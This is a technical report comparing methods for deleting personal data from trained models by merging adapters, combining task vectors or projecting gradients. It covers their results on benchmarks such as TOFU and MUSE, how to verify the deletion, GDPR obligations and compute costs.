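1. It writes every adapter in shared coordinates, as $M_t = P^\top B_tA_t\,Q$. The columns of $P$ cover all the output directions that the adapters use, and those of $Q$ all the input directions. This step loses nothing, since $PM_tQ^\top = B_tA_t$.
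2. It keeps the six strongest directions of each adapter, which hold about 90% of its squared size on average.
3. It scales down unusually large rows of $M_t$, so that a few coordinates don't dominate the sum. The largest row was 12.9 times the median.
4. It adjusts the directions of different adapters so that they don't oppose each other.
5. It adds up the results, converts them back to the original coordinates, multiplies by a coefficient and adds them to the original weights.

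The fourth step is the least obvious. A direction in an adapter has the form $\sigma u v^\top$, where $v$ is the input it responds to, $u$ is the output it produces and $\sigma$ is its strength. The overlap of two such directions, one from each of two adapters, is

$$\sigma_1\sigma_2\,(u_1 \cdot u_2)(v_1 \cdot v_2)$$

If this is negative, the two partly cancel when added. MCU looks for nearby directions in which neither $u_1 \cdot u_2$ nor $v_1 \cdot v_2$ is negative. This condition is stricter than necessary, since two negative factors also have a positive product, but it is easier to compute.

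The next table compares MCU with sequential GA-Diff after 100 requests, and with plain task arithmetic on the same adapters after 50. All figures are for Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Method | Requests | Latest forget sets, document questions | Retain set, document questions | Latest forget sets, text questions | Retain set, text questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential GA-Diff | 100 | 25.3% | 45.5% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
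| MCU | 100 | 28.7% | 75.6% | 30.9% | 75.2% |
| Task arithmetic | 50 | 42.8% | 76.5% | 47.9% | 61.3% |
| MCU | 50 | 31.4% | 85.4% | 36.5% | 70.6% |

After 100 requests, MCU's forgetting on document questions was 3.4 points worse than GA-Diff's, but its retained accuracy was 30 points higher. On text questions, MCU did better on both measures. Its accuracy on general image questions matched the original model's 76.8%. However, its retained accuracy on document questions still fell over the sequence, from 91.6% after 10 requests to 85.4% after 50 and 75.6% after 100, with most of that drop coming after the 50th request.

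A developer can skip the complicated fourth step and still get most of the improvement in forgetting over plain merging. After 50 requests, plain merging, which adds the adapters directly, left 47.9% accuracy on the forget sets. Steps 2 and 3 alone reduced this to 36.0%, and the fourth step reduced it further to 31.4%. Making the directions of different adapters fully orthogonal, instead of only preventing them from opposing each other, gave 32.8%, with slightly lower retained accuracy.

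MCU gives the same model whatever the order of the deletion requests, because it processes the adapters as a set. In the paper's tests, three orderings of the same 50 adapters gave the same model. This is useful because a model retrained without any of the forget sets wouldn't depend on the order of deletion either.

The forget scores above cover only the latest requests. For earlier ones, MCU's average rebound was 1.12 points over 100 requests, higher than GA-Diff's but much lower than MMUnlearner's. MCU's advantage over MMUnlearner in general ability is less certain. After 100 requests, MMUnlearner scored 48.0% on general image questions according to MCU's paper, but 68.0% according to *ICU-BENCH*, which used the same model and test. MCU's advantage is 28.8 points by the first figure and 8.8 by the second.

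### What happens when a request is withdrawn

Because the adapters are separate, leaving one out of the next merge might undo its deletion request. The MCU paper tested this with 20 adapters, leaving out one at a time and questioning the merged model about the omitted adapter's target.

When a target's own adapter was left out and the other 19 were combined by plain merging, accuracy on the target averaged only 5.6 points higher than with the missing adapter alone. If the removals were independent, accuracy would have returned to about 88%, the original model's level. For one target, the other 19 adapters lowered accuracy on it at least as much as its own adapter did. MCU's fourth step made the adapters more distinct and raised the average recovery from 5.6 to 12.6 points.

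The paper reports these results as differences, but the accuracies themselves can be estimated. On average, accuracy on the targets whose adapters stayed in the merge was within two points of the accuracy with each adapter alone. The full merge of 20 adapters scored 29.4% on its latest targets. A single adapter therefore leaves accuracy on its target at roughly 30%. Omitting that adapter from the merge restores accuracy to only about 43%, half that of the original model.

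A developer who removes someone's data by mistake therefore can't restore it by dropping the adapter. The developer would have to train the model on the data again, or retrain the other adapters with that person's data in the retain set.

The result also suggests a risk for people who never asked for removal. The other 19 adapters were not meant to remove the person whose adapter is missing, yet the merged model has lost about half of its accuracy on that person. The retained accuracy reported for MCU was measured on people whose data the training was designed to protect. Accuracy may be much lower for people outside both the forget sets and the retain set, so a developer should test the model on some retained people whom the training left out.

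The shared forgetting comes mainly from the adapters' outputs. Their output directions overlapped 6.6 times as much as their input directions, which suggests that the adapters respond to different people but suppress the answers in similar ways.

These figures also make the comparison with sequential GA-Diff harder to interpret. A single GA-Diff removal left 88.2% accuracy in *ICU-BENCH* but only about 30% in the leave-one-out test, although both papers list the same training objective, learning rate and number of passes. If MCU's adapters really were stronger removals, some of MCU's advantage over the sequential method comes from that strength rather than from merging.

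### Combining task vectors by vote

CATA, from Lin and colleagues, also starts every removal from the original model, but it combines sparse task vectors instead of adapters, using the sign vote described earlier.

Lin and colleagues removed five ImageNet classes in turn from a small CLIP model. With a plain average of all the vectors, accuracy on the first class fell from 64% to zero, then climbed back to 16% by the fifth request. Accuracy on the fifth class was still 34%. With voting, the first four classes stayed at zero and the fifth fell to 2%. Voting left retained accuracy at 54.3%, compared with 57.8% for the plain average and 59.4% for the original model. Sequential gradient ascent reduced retained accuracy more, especially in a larger CLIP model, where it fell from 71.7% to 6.0%. Voting kept it at 70.2% in that model.

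Voting removes conflicts, but it also makes the edit stronger. Suppose one of five requests changes a weight by 0.5 and the other four don't change it. The plain average is 0.1, while CATA averages only over the requests that changed the weight and gives 0.5. Lin and colleagues used the same scaling coefficient for both methods, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement the plain average would have gained from a larger coefficient.

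In a longer test with ten classes, accuracy on each removed class ended at 6% or less, and accuracy on the retained classes fell from 59.5% to 55.2%. The removals weren't completely stable, since accuracy had risen from 2% to 6% on the crab class and from zero to 4% on the frog class.

Results on CIFAR-100 were weaker. After five removals from the larger CLIP model, retained accuracy fell from 74.9% to 50.6%. Accuracy on the class "bed" dropped from 90% to zero when it was removed, but rose to 26% at the next request and stayed near that level for two more requests before falling to 4%. A developer who tested only the latest deletion would have missed this rebound. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the accumulated loss, but it assumes a convex loss function, which neural networks don't have. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of requests. They acknowledge that CATA gives no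 formal guarantee of deletion.

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ALKN, a method designed to prevent conflicts while the task vector is being made. ALKN masks the training gradients so that fine-tuning changes fewer weights, mainly those linked to the forget set. It also weakens a removal if earlier requests have already removed part of the same knowledge. Wuerkaixi and colleagues report that the method preserves over 95% of the model's performance and beats the alternatives on three datasets.

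Belieni and colleagues got a very different result when they ran ALKN on five TOFU requests with a 1-billion-weight Llama model. The model's usefulness score fell from 0.599 to 0.534 after the first request, 0.018 after the third and 0.004 after the fifth. A 3-billion-weight model collapsed in the same way. They were testing a rival method and tried 12 combinations of settings for ALKN, which may need more careful tuning. Even so, developers need to test ALKN on their own models and data, because it can fail this badly after three requests.

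They also say that separating the weights may not be enough, because every input passes through the whole network. Editing one group of weights can therefore still change the model's answers about data that an earlier request removed by editing another.

### Giving each request its own directions

Another approach is to make each edit have no effect on the inputs that earlier edits change. In an adapter $BA$, the rows of $A$ determine which inputs the adapter changes. If the rows of a new adapter's $A$ are orthogonal to those of an earlier adapter's $A$, the new adapter outputs zero for any input that lies entirely in the span of the earlier rows, so it can't disturb the earlier removal on those inputs.

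Keeping each new adapter at right angles to the earlier ones uses up the available directions. In the two-by-two example near the start of this report, the adapter with $A = (0.1, 0.2)$ left the output for the input $(2, -1)$ unchanged. A second adapter at right angles to the first has to respond to that input, because $(2, -1)$ is the only direction left. A third adapter can't be added, because no direction is at right angles to both.

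In general, a layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs has only $d_{\text{in}}$ mutually perpendicular directions, and each adapter of rank $r$ takes $r$ of them. The number of requests is therefore at most

$$n_{\max} = \frac{d_{\text{in}}}{r}$$

A layer with 64 inputs has room for 16 requests if each adapter has rank 4. A layer with 4,096 inputs, as in Llama-2-7B, has room for 256 requests at rank 16. Halving the rank doubles the limit but gives each removal less capacity. If the developer reserves 1,024 directions for retained inputs, the number that Unmerge needed on a language model, the limit for the larger layer falls to $(4096 - 1024)/16 = 192$ requests.

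*Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* tested this approach on the 64-input case. The researchers removed 30 classes, one at a time, from a small CIFAR-100 classifier. For each class, they trained a rank-4 adapter on the last layer to learn the class, then subtracted it. They applied the constraint throughout each adapter's training. Each cell below shows accuracy on the retained classes, then on the removed ones.

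| Requests | Plain addition, full strength | Plain addition, half strength | Orthogonal adapters, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8% / 0.0% | 56.2% / 5.6% | 58.0% / 33.8% |
| 10 | 37.6% / 1.2% | 51.9% / 13.8% | 57.2% / 48.4% |
| 20 | 25.2% / 0.3% | 45.3% / 10.4% | 58.2% / 48.0% |
| 30 | 12.7% / 0.8% | 35.2% / 10.6% | 58.1% / 53.8% |

After 30 deletion requests, the orthogonal adapters kept accuracy on the retained data at 58.1%, close to the original model's 60.4%, while plain addition reduced it to 12.7%. But with the orthogonal adapters, accuracy on the removed classes was still 53.8%, so the model had forgotten very little, and much of the stability came from the removals having become weak.

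Reducing the strength worked better for a short sequence. After five requests, plain addition at half strength had removed nearly all of the target classes, with retained accuracy less than two points below that of the orthogonal adapters.

The capacity limit explains only part of the poor forgetting. After ten requests, the adapters had taken at most 40 of the 64 directions, yet accuracy on the removed classes was already 48.4%. The study found that the free space stopped shrinking near the sixteenth request, with about 23 dimensions left. Belieni and colleagues explain that free directions may be useless because no permitted update can act on a new forget set if its inputs lie in directions that are already protected. This can happen because pictures of different animals share many features, as do the records of different customers. The formula therefore gives a maximum, and useful capacity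 can run out much earlier.

### Protecting the inputs of earlier forget sets

Belieni and colleagues protect something slightly different in their own method, Continual Orthogonal Projection, or COP. Instead of the directions that earlier adapters respond to, it protects the inputs that each layer received from earlier forget sets. After each request, COP stores the main directions of those inputs in a matrix $V$. During later requests, it changes each layer's gradient $G$ to

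$$\tilde{G} = G(I - VV^\top)$$

For any input $x$ in a protected direction, $\tilde{G}x = 0$, so the training step doesn't change the layer's output for $x$. COP also projects the retain set's gradient to keep repairs from restoring deleted data.

The researchers prove that if every input a record produces at every layer lies in protected directions, later deletion requests never change the model's output for that record. In their experiments the protection was only approximate, because they limited the number of directions stored for each request, the optimiser adjusted the step after the projection, and some weights weren't projected.

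COP changes the gradient steps in sequential unlearning but leaves the training objective as it is. It doesn't merge task vectors or adapters, and it adds nothing to inference. The table shows its effect on the 1-billion-weight Llama model after five requests, each removing two TOFU authors. Answer overlap measures how much of the correct answer the model reproduces for all ten authors. The original model scored 0.83 on answer overlap and 0.599 on usefulness.

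| Training objective | Usefulness, without COP | Usefulness, with COP | Answer overlap, without COP | Answer overlap, with COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.159 | 0.461 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.496 | 0.532 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO | 0.463 | 0.517 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Training on refusals | 0.037 | 0.465 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

COP kept gradient ascent and refusals from collapsing and made the other two methods modestly more useful, with almost no change in their forgetting. The higher answer overlap for gradient ascent and refusals isn't necessarily a failure, because without COP those models had lost most of their ability to answer anything. On a 3-billion-weight model, NPO's usefulness rose more, from 0.456 to 0.571, but its answer overlap also rose, from 0.21 to 0.33.

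COP also worked on knowledge learned in pre-training. In a test of forgetting facts about real people from the RWKU benchmark, it raised SimNPO's final usefulness from 0.620 to 0.720, with about the same forgetting. These results come from one random seed and five deletion requests.

Five requests come close to the capacity limit but do not reach it. COP stored up to 256 directions for each request, and most layers of the smaller Llama model have 2,048 inputs, so eight requests using their full allowance would fill those layers. A limit of 16 directions would leave room for 128 requests, but smaller limits also lowered usefulness. The developer therefore has to choose between more protection for each request and room for more requests, and has to retrain or start again from another model when the space runs out.

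### The compute needed to keep re-merging

Sequential unlearning takes about the same compute for each new request if the forget sets are similar in size. COP adds a forward pass over the forget set, a matrix decomposition and two small multiplications per training step. CATA can also keep the work of combining vectors constant by updating running totals instead of reprocessing every old vector.

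MCU has to process the whole adapter bank at each request. If it merges after every one of $n$ requests, the number of adapters it processes in total is

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of requests. Merging took 49 seconds for 20 adapters, 98 for 50 and 242 for 100, or about two to two and a half seconds per adapter. At 2.4 seconds each, re-merging after each of 100 requests takes 5,050 × 2.4 seconds, or 3.4 hours. Training the same 100 adapters takes about 25 hours, since GA-Diff needs three passes of 300 seconds for each request. Merging also runs on a CPU, while training needs a GPU, so at this scale it adds little to the bill.

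By the same calculation, a thousand requests would take 14 days of merging and 10 days of training. Merging may take longer than that, because MCU's fourth step repeatedly decomposes a matrix with six rows for every adapter, and the time each decomposition takes can grow with the cube of the matrix's size.

Merging less often avoids most of this work. A developer who receives a thousand requests over a year and merges once a month processes about 6,500 adapters, rather than 500,500, in a little over four hours. Monthly merges can meet the GDPR's one-month deadline if the developer schedules them so that no request waits too long. Training one adapter for each month's requests would reduce the work further and leave only 12 adapters to interfere with one another. The developer would then have no separate adapter for each person, but the leave-one-out results suggest that such adapters are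 of limited use for undoing a request.

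## Checking that the data is gone

A removal that takes little compute saves nothing if the data's influence remains, because the developer will have to remove the data again. With an exact method, the developer only has to prove that they followed the procedure. After an approximate removal, they have to test the edited model, ideally against a retrained one, but retraining takes the compute they were trying to save. Tests alone also can't settle the legal question of whether a developer who keeps unmerged adapters or stored task vectors has deleted the data.

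### Five tests and their costs

| Test | Result to look for | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the forget set in many wordings | True answers no more common than from a retrained model | Generating and judging the answers |
| Ask about similar retained data, and run general tests | Scores close to the original model's | More questions, ideally for each subgroup |
| Try to detect which records were in the training data | The same success rate as against a retrained model | A forward pass per record, and similar records that the model never saw |
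| Fine-tune the edited model briefly, then repeat the questions | True answers return no faster than a retrained model learns them | A short training run on both models |
| Quantise the edited model, then repeat the questions | No real change | Mostly the repeated questions |

The first test needs many questions, because a model may fail to answer one wording of a question but answer another, as happened in 16 to 21% of cases with LUNE. If none of $n$ independent questions gets a correct answer, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate of correct answers is below about $3/n$. The 40 questions that TOFU has for two authors therefore can't rule out a rate of 7%, and ruling out 1% takes about 300 questions. Generating 300 answers of 100 tokens each takes about as much arithmetic as training on 10,000 tokens, so asking the questions takes little compute.

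Judging the answers is harder. Many benchmarks measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, but Rezaei and colleagues point out that "the author was born in" followed by the wrong city scores well even though the fact is gone. Their GPT-4o judge avoids this problem but requires a call to a large model for every answer. By the judge's count, a retrained model still gave the true answer to 7% of the questions, so the target for unlearning is not zero.

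The third test, called *membership inference*, usually relies on the model's confidence in each record. A removal can fail this test by leaving the model unusually good at predicting the removed records or by making it unusually bad at predicting them, because both make the records stand out. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) reports a privacy score for MUSE's news articles on which a retrained model scores zero. The original model scored −99.8 and NPO with a retain term scored +109.6, so the articles still stood out after NPO, but because the model predicted them unusually badly.

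### Paying for the retrained model

On TOFU, Cai and colleagues made a task vector from the 40 questions about two authors in 24 seconds. At the same speed, training a clean model with four passes over the other 3,960 questions would take about eight minutes, or 20 times as long. If the forget set was part of the pre-training data, training a clean model would require a whole new pre-training run.

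Developers who can't retrain the model can compare its score on the forget set with its score on similar records that weren't in its training data. If the edit worked, the two scores should be close, as they were after retraining in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The comparison is misleading if retained documents repeat what the forget set contains, because a retrained model would still learn that content from them.

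A developer can also test the method on a small model and compare the result with a copy retrained without the forget set, although settings that work there may not suit the real request. If the developer retrains periodically, as CNIL allows, the next retrained model can serve as a check on the removals made since the last retraining, provided it leaves out the same forget sets and otherwise uses much the same data. This check comes too late for those requests, but the developer can use it to decide whether to trust the method for the next batch.

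### Subtraction on MUSE

In MUSE's news test, the forget set consists of BBC articles. The table gives three scores out of 100: how well the model answers questions about the removed articles, how closely it reproduces their text, and how well it answers questions about the retained articles. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) summarises MUSE results as the distance from the retrained model, with the original model at 100%. The last column applies that idea to these three scores:

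$$\text{distance} = \frac{\|m_{\text{edited}} - m_{\text{retrained}}\|}{\|m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{retrained}}\|}$$

where $m$ is the list of a model's three scores.

| Model | Removed facts | Removed text | Retained facts | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: retrained | 31.7 | 19.8 | 55.3 | 0% |
| Zhou and colleagues: original | 63.7 | 56.3 | 54.6 | 100% |
| Zhou and colleagues: plain subtraction | 62.5 | 66.7 | 50.3 | 116% |
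| Zhou and colleagues: NPO with retain term | 45.0 | 0.0 | 42.4 | 56% |
| Cai and colleagues: retrained | 32.8 | 20.2 | 56.0 | 0% |
| Cai and colleagues: original | 64.4 | 57.9 | 55.5 | 100% |
| Cai and colleagues: plain subtraction | 1.1 | 10.9 | 2.3 | 128% |
| Cai and colleagues: NPO with retain term | 64.2 | 49.4 | 52.5 | 88% |
| Cai and colleagues: weighted vector | 38.5 | 19.1 | 46.4 | 23% |

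Plain subtraction failed in opposite ways in the two papers. Zhou and colleagues followed the benchmark's version of the method, which fine-tunes the finished model on the articles, though that model has little left to learn from them. Subtracting the resulting vector left the facts it was meant to remove almost intact. On MUSE's book test, the model still reproduced the target text almost as well as before (98.9 versus 99.7).

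Cai and colleagues instead started with the model from before it was trained on any of the news. They fine-tuned it with a learning rate ten times higher than for the methods that train the model to forget, then subtracted the resulting vector at full strength. This removed nearly everything the model had learned about the news, including what it had learned from the retained articles. In both cases, the edited model was further from the retrained model than the unedited model was.

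The weighted vector, whose entries are scaled by squared gradients, came much closer than anything else in the table. NPO's distance differed by more than 30 points between the papers, so the settings matter at least as much as the choice of method.

### When low accuracy means a broken model

After plain subtraction, the model scored 1.1 on questions about the removed articles, far below the retrained model's 32.8. For example, when Cai and colleagues asked it to name a tour guide in Rome who had described conditions there as nightmarish, it produced a string of digits and full stops. It also failed a question from a retained article about the half-life of a plutonium isotope, which the original model had answered with 24,000 years. The edited model had lost the ability to answer questions, so its low score on the removed facts is no evidence of selective forgetting.

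Matching the retrained model on a single score isn't enough either. Gradient ascent with a retain term scored 33.2 on the removed facts, almost exactly the retrained model's score, but an automatic classifier rated nearly all of its answers as gibberish. A fluency check can also miss damage to the model. The same classifier gave the model edited by plain subtraction a fluency score of 0.69, not far below the retrained model's 0.85, even though the edited model could answer hardly any questions about the retained data.

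An image classifier's internal representations can show that unlearning failed even when accuracy on the removed images has dropped. Tang and colleagues measured the distance between the representations of removed and retained images and compared it with the distance in a retrained model. Methods that train on random labels lowered accuracy on the removed images but left their representations clearly separate from the rest. With plain subtraction on the pre-trained network, the distance differed from the retrained model's by 67% on average, compared with 22% before any edit. This measure also needs a retrained model, and it doesn't show whether anyone could recover the removed labels.

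### Subtraction on TOFU

TOFU's main measure, forget quality, uses the ratio of the probability that a model gives to wrong answers to the probability that it gives to the right one. A statistical test compares the distributions of this ratio in the edited and retrained models. Forget quality is the test's $p$-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the distributions were the same. A value near 1 means that the test detects no difference between the models.

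The value depends heavily on the number of questions. For the unedited model, it is 0.007 with the 40 questions about two authors and about $10^{-22}$ to $10^{-21}$ with the 400 questions about twenty authors. A good score on a small forget set may therefore mean only that the test had too little data. In the two-author experiment by Rezaei and colleagues, six of the seven methods scored 0.57 or 0.58. Among those six, however, the share of questions on which the model no longer gave the true answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.78.

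The next table gives results from Cai and colleagues for a 1-billion-weight Llama model. *Extraction strength* is the share of an answer that the model can complete correctly by itself. If the model must be given the first 30% of the answer, the score is 0.7. Each pair lists the result for removed authors first, then for retained ones.

| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Extraction, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Extraction, 20 authors |
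|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.007 | 0.74 / 0.74 | $4 \times 10^{-22}$ | 0.71 / 0.74 |
| Retrained model | 1 | 0.07 / 0.75 | 1 | 0.06 / 0.75 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.014 | 0.17 / 0.56 | $3 \times 10^{-16}$ | 0.08 / 0.15 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.014 | 0.17 / 0.66 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.09 / 0.15 |
| Plain subtraction | 0.40 | 0.08 / 0.36 | $3 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.05 / 0.11 |
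| Subtraction at half strength | 0.035 | 0.12 / 0.61 | 0.002 | 0.08 / 0.31 |
| Vector weighted by gradients | 0.51 | 0.08 / 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.27 |

Plain subtraction made the model forget two authors better than either method that trains the model to forget. But it cut extraction strength on the other 198 authors by half. The standard usefulness score didn't reflect most of that loss, falling only from 0.599 to 0.556, because it mixes questions about retained authors with questions about real authors and world facts. A developer who reports only general ability would miss the damage to the customers whose records most resemble the deleted ones.

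With twenty authors, every method lost more than half of the retained extraction strength. Halving the strength of the plain vector improved both forget quality and retention, and preserved slightly more than the weighted vector did. The weighted vector still had better forget quality and needed no search over strengths. For larger requests, a developer can therefore get much of the benefit of weighting by subtracting less of the plain vector, but may need a retrained model to choose the strength.

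Unmerge did better on a 3-billion-weight model, where Tang and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.13 after removing twenty authors, compared with 0.09 for RMU. Cai and colleagues tested a model of the same type and size, on which plain subtraction scored $6 \times 10^{-11}$ and the gradient-weighted vector scored 0.02. The comparison across papers is rough, and Tang and colleagues used a retrained model to help tune their method.

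### Whether the forgetting lasts

Customers often fine-tune or quantise a model after receiving it, so the removed knowledge has to stay gone after both. Ren and colleagues discuss recent findings that many unlearning methods may only suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Suppressed knowledge can return when someone trains the model on other data, even if they aren't trying to recover it. For comparison, the developer should fine-tune a model retrained without the removed data in the same way, since that model may also learn or guess some of the answers. If no retrained model is available, a quick return of facts that the new training data doesn't contain is still a strong warning that they were only suppressed.

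Cai and colleagues tested quantisation on their gradient-weighted vector and averaged the results over requests to remove 1%, 5% and 10% of the TOFU authors. Extraction strength rose from 0.072 to 0.095 on the removed authors and from 0.376 to 0.421 on the retained ones. Both figures moved back towards the original model's values, so rounding may have slightly weakened the edit. The change was small, and extraction strength on the removed authors stayed far below the original 0.726.

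They didn't run this test on plain subtraction, and they didn't test any of their edited models after further fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't tell from their results whether a subtracted fact will stay removed once a customer adapts the model. The developer has to test that separately, on the version customers will receive and with the kind of training those customers are likely to do.

### Is an unmerged adapter a deletion?

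With an unmerged adapter, every test result depends on whether the adapter is on. In O3's TOFU test, detaching the adapter would raise accuracy on the removed authors from 15.5% back to 85.3%, and whoever controls the server can detach it.

Adding an adapter is arguably output control rather than deletion, because it doesn't change the model's original weights. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even in a mathematical form that looks nothing like the original records. Keeping the weights may itself count as using the data, since the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) list storage among the operations on personal data that the GDPR covers. In practice, someone may also steal the weights, an engineer may load the model without its adapter,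 or another team may build a new product on the unedited version.

The opposing argument is that an adapter is enough if only the operator holds the weights, because users see only the model's answers and can't detach the adapter. If those answers pass the tests, users learn no more about the removed person than they would from a retrained model, and the person is protected within minutes rather than after the next training run. Merging the adapter into the model isn't obviously safer if the operator keeps the original weights, as methods such as MCU and CATA require.

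This second argument works better for copyright or harmful content, where the aim is often to stop the model from producing something. Ren and colleagues similarly suggest that data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. For personal data, the EDPB opinion covers the means reasonably likely to be used by "the controller or another person", and the controller is normally the operator, who can switch the adapter off at any time. An operator could reply that strict access controls make this unlikely, but would have to convince the authority. It is safer to use an unmerged adapter as a temporary measure until the next retraining, as CNIL allows with output filters.

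### Stored vectors and adapters

A stored forget vector may hold the deleted data in a more concentrated form than the model did. The developer made the vector by training on the forget set alone, so adding it to its starting model at full strength produces a model fine-tuned on exactly the data that someone asked to have erased. An EDPB opinion concludes that a generative model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to imitate that voice can't be anonymous. A forget vector differs in that the developer keeps it to suppress the data, but the opinion also covers models that weren't designed to reveal personal data, if someone could extract that data by reasonable means.

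The task vector file is of little use without the base model, which might limit the harm if the vector leaked alone, but that is no protection when the developer stores both. An adapter trained on refusals probably contains fewer of the facts, because its training answers leave them out. It still has to respond to questions about the person, so it may reveal whose data the developer removed.

A developer who merges an edit into the model can then delete the vector and keep the test results, a log of the procedure and a hash of the file. The GDPR expects organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, and these records may provide the evidence without preserving the data. Methods that recombine a bank of adapters at every request require the developer to keep the adapters. The developer can check them by adding each stored vector to its starting model and running the question and membership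 tests on the result. If the deleted answers come back, the developer should treat the file as personal data.

### What the law leaves open

Under the EDPB opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract the data from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, even by accident. The opinion leaves national authorities to assess this case by case and sets no numerical threshold for either likelihood. It therefore doesn't settle whether a 7% rate of true answers, or a membership score two points above a retrained model's, would be acceptable.

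Anonymity is also a different question from erasure, because a model may no longer hold data about the person who complained but still hold data about thousands of others. The opinion frames its two conditions as a test of the whole model, although it would be natural to apply them to that person alone. If the whole model becomes anonymous and operating it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, but few developers of large language models could rely on that after removing one person's records.

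If the original training was unlawful, authorities can impose fines, temporary limits on use or erasure of the data, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. Under the EDPB's opinion, a company that deploys someone else's model should also check whether the model was developed unlawfully, so a customer may ask for evidence of removals too.

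The newer drafts don't close these gaps. The EDPB guidelines on scraping, adopted for consultation in July 2026, list measures against memorisation and regurgitation (a model repeating its training data) as ways to reduce the risk to individuals. Such measures help a developer argue that its interest in scraping outweighs the interests of the people concerned. A suppressing adapter might count as one, but the 2024 opinion separates these extra measures from what the GDPR already requires. The adapter could therefore help justify the training without satisfying an erasure request. The draft also doesn't cover an organisation's own data, such as customer records. Comments on it closed on 30 October, according to *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026).

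The EDPB has also put its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) out for consultation. These could affect the test for models, because the EDPB told authorities in its 2024 opinion to follow the most recent guidance on anonymisation.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't edit the copies that other people have downloaded. Ren and colleagues note that under Article 17, an organisation that has made personal data public must take reasonable steps to tell others who process the data about an erasure request. It is unclear whether releasing a model that has memorised the data counts as making the data public.

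Britain's regulator, the Information Commission, published expectations for developers of generative AI in October 2026, including on individuals' rights. Jameson's *Mind the gap* finds that they are broadly in line with the EU's but differ in practical detail and required documentation. A developer that serves both markets may therefore need different records for the same removal.

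## Adding up the costs: when the savings last

The cheapest removal method overall depends mostly on how many training tokens retraining would have to repeat and how many tokens the model serves afterwards. GPU and storage prices matter much less.

### The total-cost formula

Over a period of $T$ months with $N$ deletion requests, a removal method costs

$$C = K + Nu + v\sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j + p\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t + q f Q$$

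The terms are, in order:

- **Preparation.** $K$ is whatever the developer spends before any request arrives, such as training in separate parts.
- **Removals.** $u$ is the cost of making, tuning and testing one edit.
- **Merging.** The developer merges $m$ times, with $n_j$ adapters in merge number $j$, and $v$ is the cost of merging one adapter.
- **Storage.** $S_t$ is the number of gigabytes stored in month $t$, and $p$ is the price of a gigabyte for a month.
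- **Extra inference.** $Q$ is the number of tokens served, $q$ is the cost of serving one token with the unedited model, and $f$ is the average fraction that unmerged adapters and any router add to it.

Retraining is simpler. If one run costs $R$, then $m$ runs cost $mR$, however many requests each run covers.

With stacked adapters, $f$ grows as requests arrive. If each adapter adds a fraction $f_1$ and the requests arrive evenly, about $N/2$ adapters are running on average, so $f \approx f_1N/2$. The last term is then proportional to the number of requests times the traffic, unlike any other term.

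The formula leaves out lost quality, which has no market price, so comparing two totals is fair only if both models pass the same tests.

### When an unmerged adapter cancels the saving

Suppose a developer attaches one adapter instead of retraining once. Training a model with $P$ weights takes about $6P$ operations per token, of which $2P$ are for the forward pass and $4P$ for the backward pass. Retraining on $D$ tokens therefore takes $6PD$ operations. Serving a token takes about $2P$, and the adapter adds $2Pf$. The saving is gone when

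$$2PfQ = 6PD, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q = \frac{3D}{f}$$

Model size cancels out, so it doesn't affect the break-even point. A rank-16 adapter on matrices 4,096 wide gives $f = 0.78\%$. At that value, break-even comes after about 38 billion tokens if $D$ is 100 million, and after about 4 quadrillion if $D$ is 10 trillion.

Suppose a question and its answer together take 1,000 tokens. A service that handles a billion questions a day would reach 38 billion tokens within an hour and 4 quadrillion in ten and a half years. A service that handles a thousand questions a day would take 105 years to reach 38 billion.

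This calculation leaves out the compute needed to make the adapter and the part of the model's compute that grows with the length of the text. It also assumes that each adapter saves a whole retraining. If $n$ stacked adapters replace a single retraining that would have covered all $n$ requests, break-even comes $n$ times sooner.

The most important assumption is that cost is proportional to the number of operations. Tran and Yu measured an adapter's overhead at about 10% of the time for the base multiplications with their software on an H100, and at 42% with ordinary vLLM. Using 10% instead of 0.78% lowers break-even to 3 billion tokens for the smaller run and 300 trillion for the larger one. GPUs also usually do less useful arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train. If training reaches 40% of a GPU's peak speed and serving only 10%, each operation takes four times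 as much GPU time in serving, which lowers break-even by another factor of four.

### Current prices

AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists an H100 reserved in advance at $5.19 an hour in most US regions and $4.72 in other countries, before a price update due in October 2026. Smaller cloud companies charge less. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals at these companies was $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53.

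GPU rental prices change quickly. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported a rise from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour for a machine with eight H200s, and AWS now lists the same machine at $47.76. But a change in the GPU price affects retraining, adapter training and inference, so it rarely changes which of them is cheapest.

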